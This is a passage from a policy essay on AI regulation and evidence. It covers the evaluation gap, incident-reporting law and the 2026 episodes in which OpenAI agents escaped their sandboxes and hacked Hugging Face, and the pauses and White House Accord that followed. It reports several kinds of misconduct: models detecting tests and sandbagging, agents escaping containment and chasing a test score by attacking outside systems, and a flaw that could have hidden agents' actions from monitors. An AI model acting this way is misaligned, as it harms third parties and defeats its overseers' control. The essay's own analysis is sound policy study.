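Hacking, the skill that made Claude Mythos Preview dangerous, is unusually easy to test because an attack either gets into the target or fails. A government that wants a regulatory trigger for biological weapons, loss of control or damage to children's education needs a detector that works about as well as a hacking test, and for many dangers nobody has one. A slow detector lengthens *T*, so the diffusion lag may run out before any response begins.

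### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

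Collingridge described a similar dilemma, but he expected wide use to reveal a technology's faults eventually. Bengio and colleagues give reasons why the evidence about AI may stay poor even after it is widely used. Researchers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given answer. Developers withhold much of what they know about their training data and internal tests, and the leading companies run more capable systems internally than they sell. Outside scientists cannot repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

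The evidence is also much better for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harm from AI-generated media and for security vulnerabilities. For dangers that future models might bring, they rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. A government that waited for proof in every case would therefore regulate fake images before loss of control, regardless of which was more severe.

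The report makes no policy recommendations, and it describes the dilemma without giving a reason to fear one mistake more than the other. It also treats the supply of evidence largely as something governments must accept, although it describes recent rules on testing and disclosure favorably. Governments can do a good deal to get evidence sooner.

### Who produces the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence. Their central objection is to a standard of proof so high that it blocks the rules that would produce that evidence. They are responding to a loose coalition that includes Lofgren and Newsom, who were involved in the dispute over SB 1047, and the venture capitalist Martin Casado. Casado wants lawmakers to leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond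 that of ordinary computer systems.

Casper and colleagues first argue that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. The chatbot could do no direct harm, but other developers could have learned from the decisions that led to this behaviour. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report.

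Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily spot a model's insults about a group of people and train it to stop, but subtler prejudices survive in its choice of words. An unprecedented failure has no earlier cases to measure. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues list those successes among the reasons engineers neglected safety warnings.

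Who does the research may also matter. Birhane and colleagues, whom the paper cites, examined 100 influential articles on machine learning from 2008 to 2019 and found far more in them about performance than about users' rights or ethics. Another study found that a large majority of computer science professors had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Casper and colleagues compare the situation to the disputes over tobacco and climate change, in which industries called for more research in order to delay regulation.

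They direct some of this criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, including Stoica, who wanted strong evidence of risk before any "highly committal" policy. Five had company ties that the article did not disclose. The researchers later added a note that several had unlisted affiliations, without saying which.

The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be insincere, but not that the demand for evidence about AI is. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, whereas much of the evidence about advanced AI is missing. Casper and colleagues also concentrate on pressures that hide harm, but other pressures exaggerate it. A developer can advertise a model's power by describing how dangerous it is, and Anthropic had a commercial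 interest in its finding that a Chinese rival's model was easy to misuse. A regulator therefore has reason to distrust both alarming and reassuring evidence from interested parties, and needs a way to check it.

### Duties to disclose and limits on development

In the more original part of the paper, Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They concede that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt a process rule sooner.

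The paper lists fifteen such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, report on the models' risks, hire outside assessors, monitor how people use the models after release, report incidents, and document their security and their procedures for shutting down a model. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up public AI institutes. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine measures in full and five in part, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a public institute. American state laws passed since then have added several, including incident reporting.

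One reason to require developers to keep records is that companies otherwise have a motive not to. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible fault may later implicate the company in court. If every developer must keep similar records, and a judge can compare them, a company with poor precautions can no longer protect itself by writing nothing down.

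When prof serious argued that restrictions preserve ignorance, the engineer was objecting to limits on experiments. Most of the fifteen measures would not limit experiments, and they would supply data that the engineer's observatory needs, so they conflict with that argument less than they seem to. The two sides could probably agree on a first law to collect this data, but would start to disagree when somebody proposed a second to restrict what the data revealed.

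Some rules fall on both sides of the distinction. If an outside assessor needs two months to examine a model before release, requiring the assessment also delays deployment by two months. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering too many models "practically negligible" because it is only some unnecessary paperwork. That is fair for registration but less obviously true of full risk assessments, although Casper and colleagues note that the largest developers had already promised to do them.

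A badly written duty to disclose can reduce the evidence available. If a company must publish any alarming test result but may decide which tests to run, the easiest way to comply is to avoid the tests most likely to cause alarm. Lawmakers can prevent this by requiring companies to run particular tests and publish the results.

Disclosure alone also does not slow proliferation. A developer could file a complete and honest report on a dangerous model and publish the weights the next day. Leahy and his co-authors could reasonably say that a government that required only disclosure had accepted proliferation, even if it was better informed about it.

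### Evidence that does not need a victim

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Fei-Fei Li and other experts produced for Newsom after his veto, counts "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis" as evidence. This includes comparisons with earlier technologies, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Randomised trials can often be required in medicine, but according to the report, the science of AI evaluation is too immature for a similar rule.

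Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised, and Li was a co-author. In the California report, they and their co-authors recommend several kinds of "evidence-generating policy", including more transparency from developers, whistleblower protection and third-party assessments. So by June 2025, people who had been on opposite sides of the argument about evidence were recommending many of the same first steps.

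A legislature that accepted the Californian definition could no longer reject a bill simply because nobody had been hurt, but it would still have to decide how far to trust each kind of evidence. Engineers can check a simulation of a power grid against real blackouts, while a simulation of a society with much more capable AI rests largely on its designers' assumptions. Historical comparison has a similar weakness, because the conclusion depends on which case someone chooses. Tobacco supports acting early, while the swine flu vaccine of 1976 supports waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, calling it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AGI because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate.

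One part of the calculation, what insurers would owe after a disaster, may be easier to estimate. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The Treasury Department collects the terrorism figures for a programme under which the government shares very large losses with insurers. In an AI version, officials might describe an attack that shuts down the hospitals of three states for a week, and each insurer would work out from its policies what it would owe.

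This would measure the cost of a disaster but not its likelihood, and the cost alone is useful. Suppose the insurers arrive at $50 billion, and a proposed safety rule would cost developers $100 million a year. The rule is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. People who disagree about the danger of AI could then argue about whether the rule would lower the chance by that much.

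Insurers, though, know most about losses they have agreed to cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI. If a policy excludes AI, its holder's AI losses would be missing from the insurers' total, however large they were. The Treasury would have to ask about uninsured losses too, and insurers' estimates of those would involve more guesswork. The estimates would also be weakest for the largest disasters. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the insurance market can cover.

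### Tests that models recognise

A capability trigger depends on tests, and test results often differ from what a model does in use. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". Some tests overstate a model's ability, as when it answers a multiple-choice question correctly by a shortcut that would not help it with real work. Other tests miss faults. In one study cited in their report, models trained to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable models.

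Better test design can correct some of these errors. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is harder to address because it tends to grow as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release model considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, the share of tests in which signs inside the model connect its awareness to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2 and between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic said little or nothing about how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour,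 or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether to trust the safety results a little less or a great deal less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does list among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

How much a model's awareness of being tested weakens a trigger depends on what the test measures. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test. Awareness can spoil a test of ability only if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are much less reliable. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than usual, or it may act recklessly because it treats the victims as imaginary. A trigger for hacking skill is therefore likely to be more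 reliable than a trigger for loss of control.

In the worked example with a harm of 80 a year, holding back a system that nobody could later stop was worthwhile if the test caught more than about 29% of dangerous systems. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous systems that don't hide would meet this standard if fewer than about 64% of dangerous systems hid successfully.

If the harm is 2,000 a year, releasing a system that has passed the test is better than never releasing it only if the test catches more than about 95% of dangerous systems. This test would fall short of that even if none of those systems hid their dangerous behavior. A mediocre test can therefore justify delaying a release without being good enough to justify allowing one.

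While tests are this weak, a duty to prove that a system is safe from dangers of that size amounts to a ban. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a red team that finds no problems has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or access.

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by making it more realistic, but a test with real targets could hurt someone. They can also examine the model's internal workings for awareness of being tested, as Anthropic does, or study records of how the model behaves with ordinary customers. Those records are the most realistic evidence available, but they exist only after release.

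### What counts as an incident

Incident reports are meant to supply evidence from real use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for collecting them because no safety policy will prevent every bad outcome. They add that existing regulators may already have the powers to deal with many of the problems reported. There have been few reports so far, which Bengio and colleagues say makes it difficult to tell how well companies' precautions work.

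Even when reporting is compulsory, it informs a government only about the incidents the law defines. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require that someone has died or been injured, either because an outsider gained access to a model's weights or because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

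On a plain reading, the definition sorts events like this:

| Event | Must the developer report it under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is injured | No |
| The thieves use the copy, and somebody is injured | Yes |
| A criminal uses a commercial model to attack a hospital, and one patient dies | No |
| A model breaks into a real company's network during a test, without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone | No |
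| A model in ordinary use deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe | Yes |

The gap in the first row is the most serious for proliferation. The capability spreads at the time of the theft, but the law lets the developer keep the theft secret until the copy has hurt someone, and by then the copy may have been in use for months.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly. It covers the death of even one person, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. These are all harms that have already happened, so the definition leaves out near misses. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fills part of the gap by adding serious security breaches, including the theft of model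 weights.

A wider definition would produce more reports than an agency could read. Users constantly try to get around the safeguards of popular models, and a duty to report every success would make the important cases hard to find. A regulator could ask for immediate notice of a few serious events, such as any theft of weights, and a monthly count of the rest. A sudden rise in the count might be an early sign that a new technique was spreading.

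An incident can go unnoticed for months before anyone can report it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which a model had reached real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed some records and that the company found a January incident only in August. A fifteen-day reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that seven-month delay. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records to search. Victims could report incidents instead, but a hospital seldom knows whether an intruder used a model, or which one.

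### Sudden harm and slow harm

A harm trigger works best when damage is sudden and has an obvious cause. If a hospital's AI agent deletes patient records, the staff will notice within hours, and the hospital's logs will show what happened. If an attacker used a downloaded model to destroy the same records, the staff would notice just as quickly, but investigators might never find out that AI was involved. In that case, a rule that waits for proof of harm from AI would not take effect.

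Slow or scattered damage is harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of people using AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but only limited data on how common or severe these harms are. They report that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and that a small share of these users show signs of growing loneliness. But lonely people may also be more likely to download the apps. The early evidence on jobs was similarly hard to interpret, with no effect on total employment but some decline in demand for people starting out in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

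Proving a diffuse harm can take many years. Suppose a country's losses from fraud typically vary by about 5% from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and AI then raises them permanently by 3%. A statistician who knows the earlier average well, and who wants the increase to be twice its standard error, would need about eleven years of data, whereas a 20% rise would be clear after one year. By the time the 3% rise was proven, developers would have replaced the models responsible many times and could say that the new version was safe, a response the European Environment Agency has observed with other technologies.

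Comparing schools with and without AI, for example, can shorten the wait for evidence of slow harm, but only while some schools still don't use AI. A government that wants this evidence therefore has to arrange the comparison early. Temporarily limiting adoption for this purpose would produce knowledge rather than prevent it, which is an exception to prof serious's claim about restrictions.

Slow harm is a stronger reason for early limits when it is also hidden. When AI displaces workers, the losses show up in employment figures fairly soon, and a government can help the unemployed even while economists argue about the cause. Other damage stays hidden for years, as it did with asbestos. If AI tutors weakened children's ability to reason for themselves, the effect might not show until those children left school. A rule triggered by detected harm could protect later pupils, but it would come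 too late for the first ones.

Bengio and colleagues note that private firms invest less in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It is also unclear how well liability law can deal with AI. ITIF's proposal to penalise companies after harm occurs is therefore weakest for slow harms, which regulators are also slowest to detect.

The largest disasters might be obvious at once and still leave their cause in doubt. Scientists and governments still disagree, years later, about how COVID-19 began. If someone started a pandemic with the help of AI, investigators would have to trace the pathogen to its source and then establish what part a model had played. If that model had run on a private computer, the evidence might be gone before anyone knew to look for it.

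## Whether detection leads to action: the incidents of 2026

Some disasters may never be traced to an AI model, but the cause of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, was clear. OpenAI confirmed that its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken in. OpenAI could shut the agents down, and the American government had authority over OpenAI. Acting on detected harm should work about as well in these conditions as it ever will.

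### The July attack and the first pause

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model when AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that thousands of agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment in which the company tests its models, and that hundreds joined the attack. The agents had singled out Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to stop it. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) says OpenAI officials had been "caught unaware".

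OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It checked each kind of work before letting that work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

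The main lasting change was in monitoring. Before the attack, OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, not every run in which a model used tools. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is an if-then commitment with a response lag of about an hour.

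The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. If only one company adopts it, that company has higher costs than its rivals, which is a reason to require it of every company.

### Whether rivals stopped

Other companies soon reported intrusions by their own models. Meta disclosed one in August, and by mid-September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during tests. Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

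ABC News found that, of the cases known by mid-August, only OpenAI's involved a model escaping from a closed test. In the others, somebody had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. A company can prevent that kind of failure by checking its connections, but escapes become harder to prevent as models get better at finding weaknesses.

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the company as the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

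These pauses count against the most pessimistic account of race dynamics, in which no developer can stop unless its rivals do. OpenAI and Anthropic, close competitors both reportedly preparing to go public, each stopped some training without any agreement between them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic paused only months after version 3.0 of its policy dropped its general promise to do so.

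But each company was responding to its own incidents, and each stopped only part of its work for a few weeks. A developer loses little of its lead in a pause that short. The pauses also had no effect on developers elsewhere, such as Z.ai, which introduced GLM-5.3 in August.

In a July letter, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

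### A capability trigger in August

OpenAI also slowed its work that summer because of a test result. On 7 August it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI noted that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the company was responding to capability alone. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

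OpenAI then concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. Its *Path to Astra* says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. By early September it was satisfied with those protections. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that GPT-6 Astra had begun to reach customers a few days earlier, about a month after the first warning and less than two months after the attack.

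The capability trigger worked as its supporters intended, bringing in safeguards before release and before this model had hurt anyone. OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough, and the trigger did not require outside approval for the release.

### The September escape and the second pause

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The incident was nearly harmless by itself, but it was the first of its kind that the company had reported since announcing its improvements in August, and Kahn concluded that those improvements were insufficient.

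OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had again paused the training of its most advanced models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, but the public learned this three weeks later, from coverage of the company's announcement such as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had barred internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, and its maintainers have since released corrected versions.

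| Start | What the company paused or delayed | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic: training of unreleased models | Intrusions during tests | "Several weeks" |
| August | OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | Test results | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most advanced models | Escape on 20 September | Until 1 October, 11 days after the escape |
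| November | Anthropic: large-scale training of its next model | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |

The shortest pause in the table followed a failure of the safeguards that had ended an earlier pause. Its brevity might be reasonable, since closing a narrow gap can take less time than rebuilding a whole research system, but outsiders could not easily judge. Earlier in the year, a review by METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said in October that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

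Three days before training restarted, OpenAI had itself proposed a stricter standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those nuclear operators prepare. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that a safety case for AI could not yet be as rigorous as a nuclear one.

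Such a rule would be precautionary, because the developer would have to justify continuing before anyone had shown that the next run was dangerous. It would also impose the burden of proof earlier than most proposals do. A check before release would not have prevented the July attack, which happened inside the company's own testing programme.

### The White House Accord

President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". His administration's main response to the incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord's title does not refer to the systems that MIRI wants to ban.

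The accord has four parts, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls layers of control. They had no deadlines until December. After a meeting with the companies, the White House published the dates given by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Commitment | What the companies agreed to do, and when |
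|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including unintended hacking | Announce a plan by 31 December; have minimum standards in place by 31 January |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | Form it by 31 December |
| An independent external auditor | Hire one by 31 December; no date for finishing the audit |
| An independent committee of the board of directors | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

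The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for a company that misses a date. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". According to the text of the accord, it may make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

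If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have hired their auditors a little over five months after OpenAI discovered the July attack. Hacking skill has recently taken four to seven months to spread from closed models to open-weight ones. Responding through the accord would therefore take about as long as the skill takes to spread, even though the accord required no new law.

The accord also does little about proliferation. It is designed to stop companies from losing control of models during training and use, which was the problem in July. None of its four parts restricts the publication of weights, so a company could satisfy all of them and still publish a dangerous model. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and neither did Amazon, whose Ergo was the leading American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison.

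In June, the government showed that it could act within days when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. In September, it had much stronger evidence of harm but chose a voluntary agreement. The responses seem to have differed because of what officials wanted to prevent and what powers they already had. Export law already let them control foreign access, but it was not written to govern how an American company trains a model at home.

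The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes and calls a hotline. If Chinese AI agents escaped from a test and began to attack American hospitals, a prompt warning could save days of investigation. The channel can therefore shorten *T* for the country that receives the warning, but it does not shorten *R*, because neither country has agreed to take any particular action after a call. It also works only if the country where the incident began is willing to admit to it.

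### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delay

Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, before he signed the accord. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work on-site with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first proposal and has begun working with such evaluators.

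In November he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way of controlling the pace of frontier development as a whole. The government would be able to block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

A company that waited that long alone could lose much of its lead over open-weight models, since the recent leading ones were between about 60 and 130 days behind the best closed models when they came out. Amodei wants the rule to bind all American frontier developers, and he relies on export controls to hold back Chinese ones. He opposes a complete pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.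 He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely.

On 30 November Anthropic began to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this, which makes it the only pause in the earlier table that did not respond to a particular event or test. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes to require by law. The difference gives some idea of how much more caution a company may accept when its rivals are bound too.

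The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a short postponement is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies are not waiting. The estimate measures only timing, so the delay could reduce the risk by more than it suggests if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its systems much harder to escape from or steal from.

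### Two readings of the same months

Someone who favours acting on detected harm can point out that the system corrected itself. When OpenAI discovered the July attack, it immediately moved to stop it. The company paused, brought in outside reviewers, and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic also tightened its own systems. The known damage consisted mainly of intrusions, attacks that affected some government websites, and private images leaked from ChatGPT users. These harms are real but modest compared with the disasters that early regulation is meant to prevent. The search for weaknesses also made Brotli safer for people who had never used an AI model. A licensing law might have delayed useful models for years to avoid harms that the companies dealt with in weeks.

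Critics can answer that detection had already failed by the time it seemed to work. Until late September, all the incidents OpenAI had disclosed dated from 20 July or earlier. There were dozens of them, and the company acknowledged them only after the attack on Hugging Face. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. The warning signs existed, but either nobody was looking for them or the people who saw them could not get a response. An observatory like the one prof serious proposes might have helped if companies had to report near misses to it, which California's law mostly does not require.

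Development also continued. OpenAI released its most dangerous model to date within two months of the attack. On the day of the accord, while training of its most advanced models was still stopped, it presented products meant to make AI more independent. No binding federal rule had followed by early December. A commentator known as Roon, widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, greeted the August pauses as a possible success for the employees' letter but added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

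The first reading is fair to the companies' conduct after they discovered the attack, but it gives too much credit to a policy of waiting. The damage was small largely because of the goal the agents happened to have. Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI's agents had been seeking a high score on their test rather than carrying out a longer-term plan, and Anthropic described a model that was too willing to do harm to finish its task. If the quickest way to a high score had involved a hospital's records, the same failure of containment could have been far worse. Stopping the agents also depended on the models running on OpenAI's own computers. If a similar swarm had been running on downloaded weights, calling one company would not have been enough to stop it.

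Five months without a federal law does not prove that none will come, since fifteen months passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and SB 53 taking effect. But the delay does show that a government that has not prepared a response should not expect to have one before a capability spreads.

A government that merely waits for harm accepts proliferation in the sense that it foresees and permits the spread, but Trump went further. He praised the companies for building a technology that he said would bring "unbelievable growth", and he rejected slowing down in principle. His administration's own statements directly support the charge that it chose the race. However, that criticism applies to a government that wanted speed. A reactive government that had meant to act on the July attack might have behaved differently.

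### When crises produce rules

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy tends to change when, at the same time, a problem becomes hard to deny, a workable solution is already available and the politics are favourable. The response to the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 illustrates how much the second condition matters. Fallout crossed into other countries, and Swedish workers detected it before Moscow admitted the accident. Within five months, states had agreed on two treaties, one requiring early notice of nuclear accidents and the other arranging assistance. They could act so quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, employed people who could draft the treaties, and had the Soviet Union as a member.

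A severe disaster can lead to less action without prior preparation. COVID-19 killed many millions of people, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prevent the next pandemic. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but it produced only a non-binding international action plan, even though the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed.

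The July attack met some of the conditions for a successful warning shot better than others:

| Condition | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| It comes early enough to act on | Yes, if the more capable models that people fear are still to come |
| People can see and feel the harm | Weakly; the victim was a technology company and most people noticed no change |
| It is sudden and surprising | At first, but dozens of later disclosures may have made such incidents seem normal |
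| People agree that AI caused it | Yes; OpenAI confirmed it |
| It makes people want limits on AI | Partly |
| A response is ready | Companies could pause; the federal government had no law prepared |

The fifth condition is easy to overlook. An attack by AI can increase demand for AI, because defenders want better tools. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, responded to the attack on his company by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender", and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Both are sensible reactions to a security problem, but neither would slow the race. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report pressure in the other direction from Team Human, a newly launched public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

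*The Compendium* had predicted that people would dispute whether a warning shot had crossed the line. In 2026 people accepted that the attack had happened but disagreed about what it meant. Those who expect superintelligence to escape human control see a model that harms strangers for a better score as an early version of that danger. Others see a training fault that engineers can correct. The companies' explanation, that reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating, is compatible with both views.

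Three Mile Island is probably the closest precedent, since it too did little physical harm. The American nuclear industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months. The institute set standards, inspected plants and compared their performance, so the operators of badly run plants had to answer to their peers. It is often regarded as a success for self-policing, and the White House Accord shares some of its features. But the nuclear companies also answered to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already licensed reactors and could tighten its rules on training and emergency planning after the accident. The accord's signatories have no comparable federal regulator.

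Chatham House's advice to draft agreements before a crisis would help with part of this. Amodei's outline could serve as such a draft if Congress took it up, and so could a contingent statute or the legal side of MIRI's off switch. But a draft has no force until somebody adopts it. If OpenAI's agents attacked another company tomorrow, a federal official who wanted to stop OpenAI's next training run would still have to ask the company to agree, or try to adapt powers that Congress wrote for other purposes.
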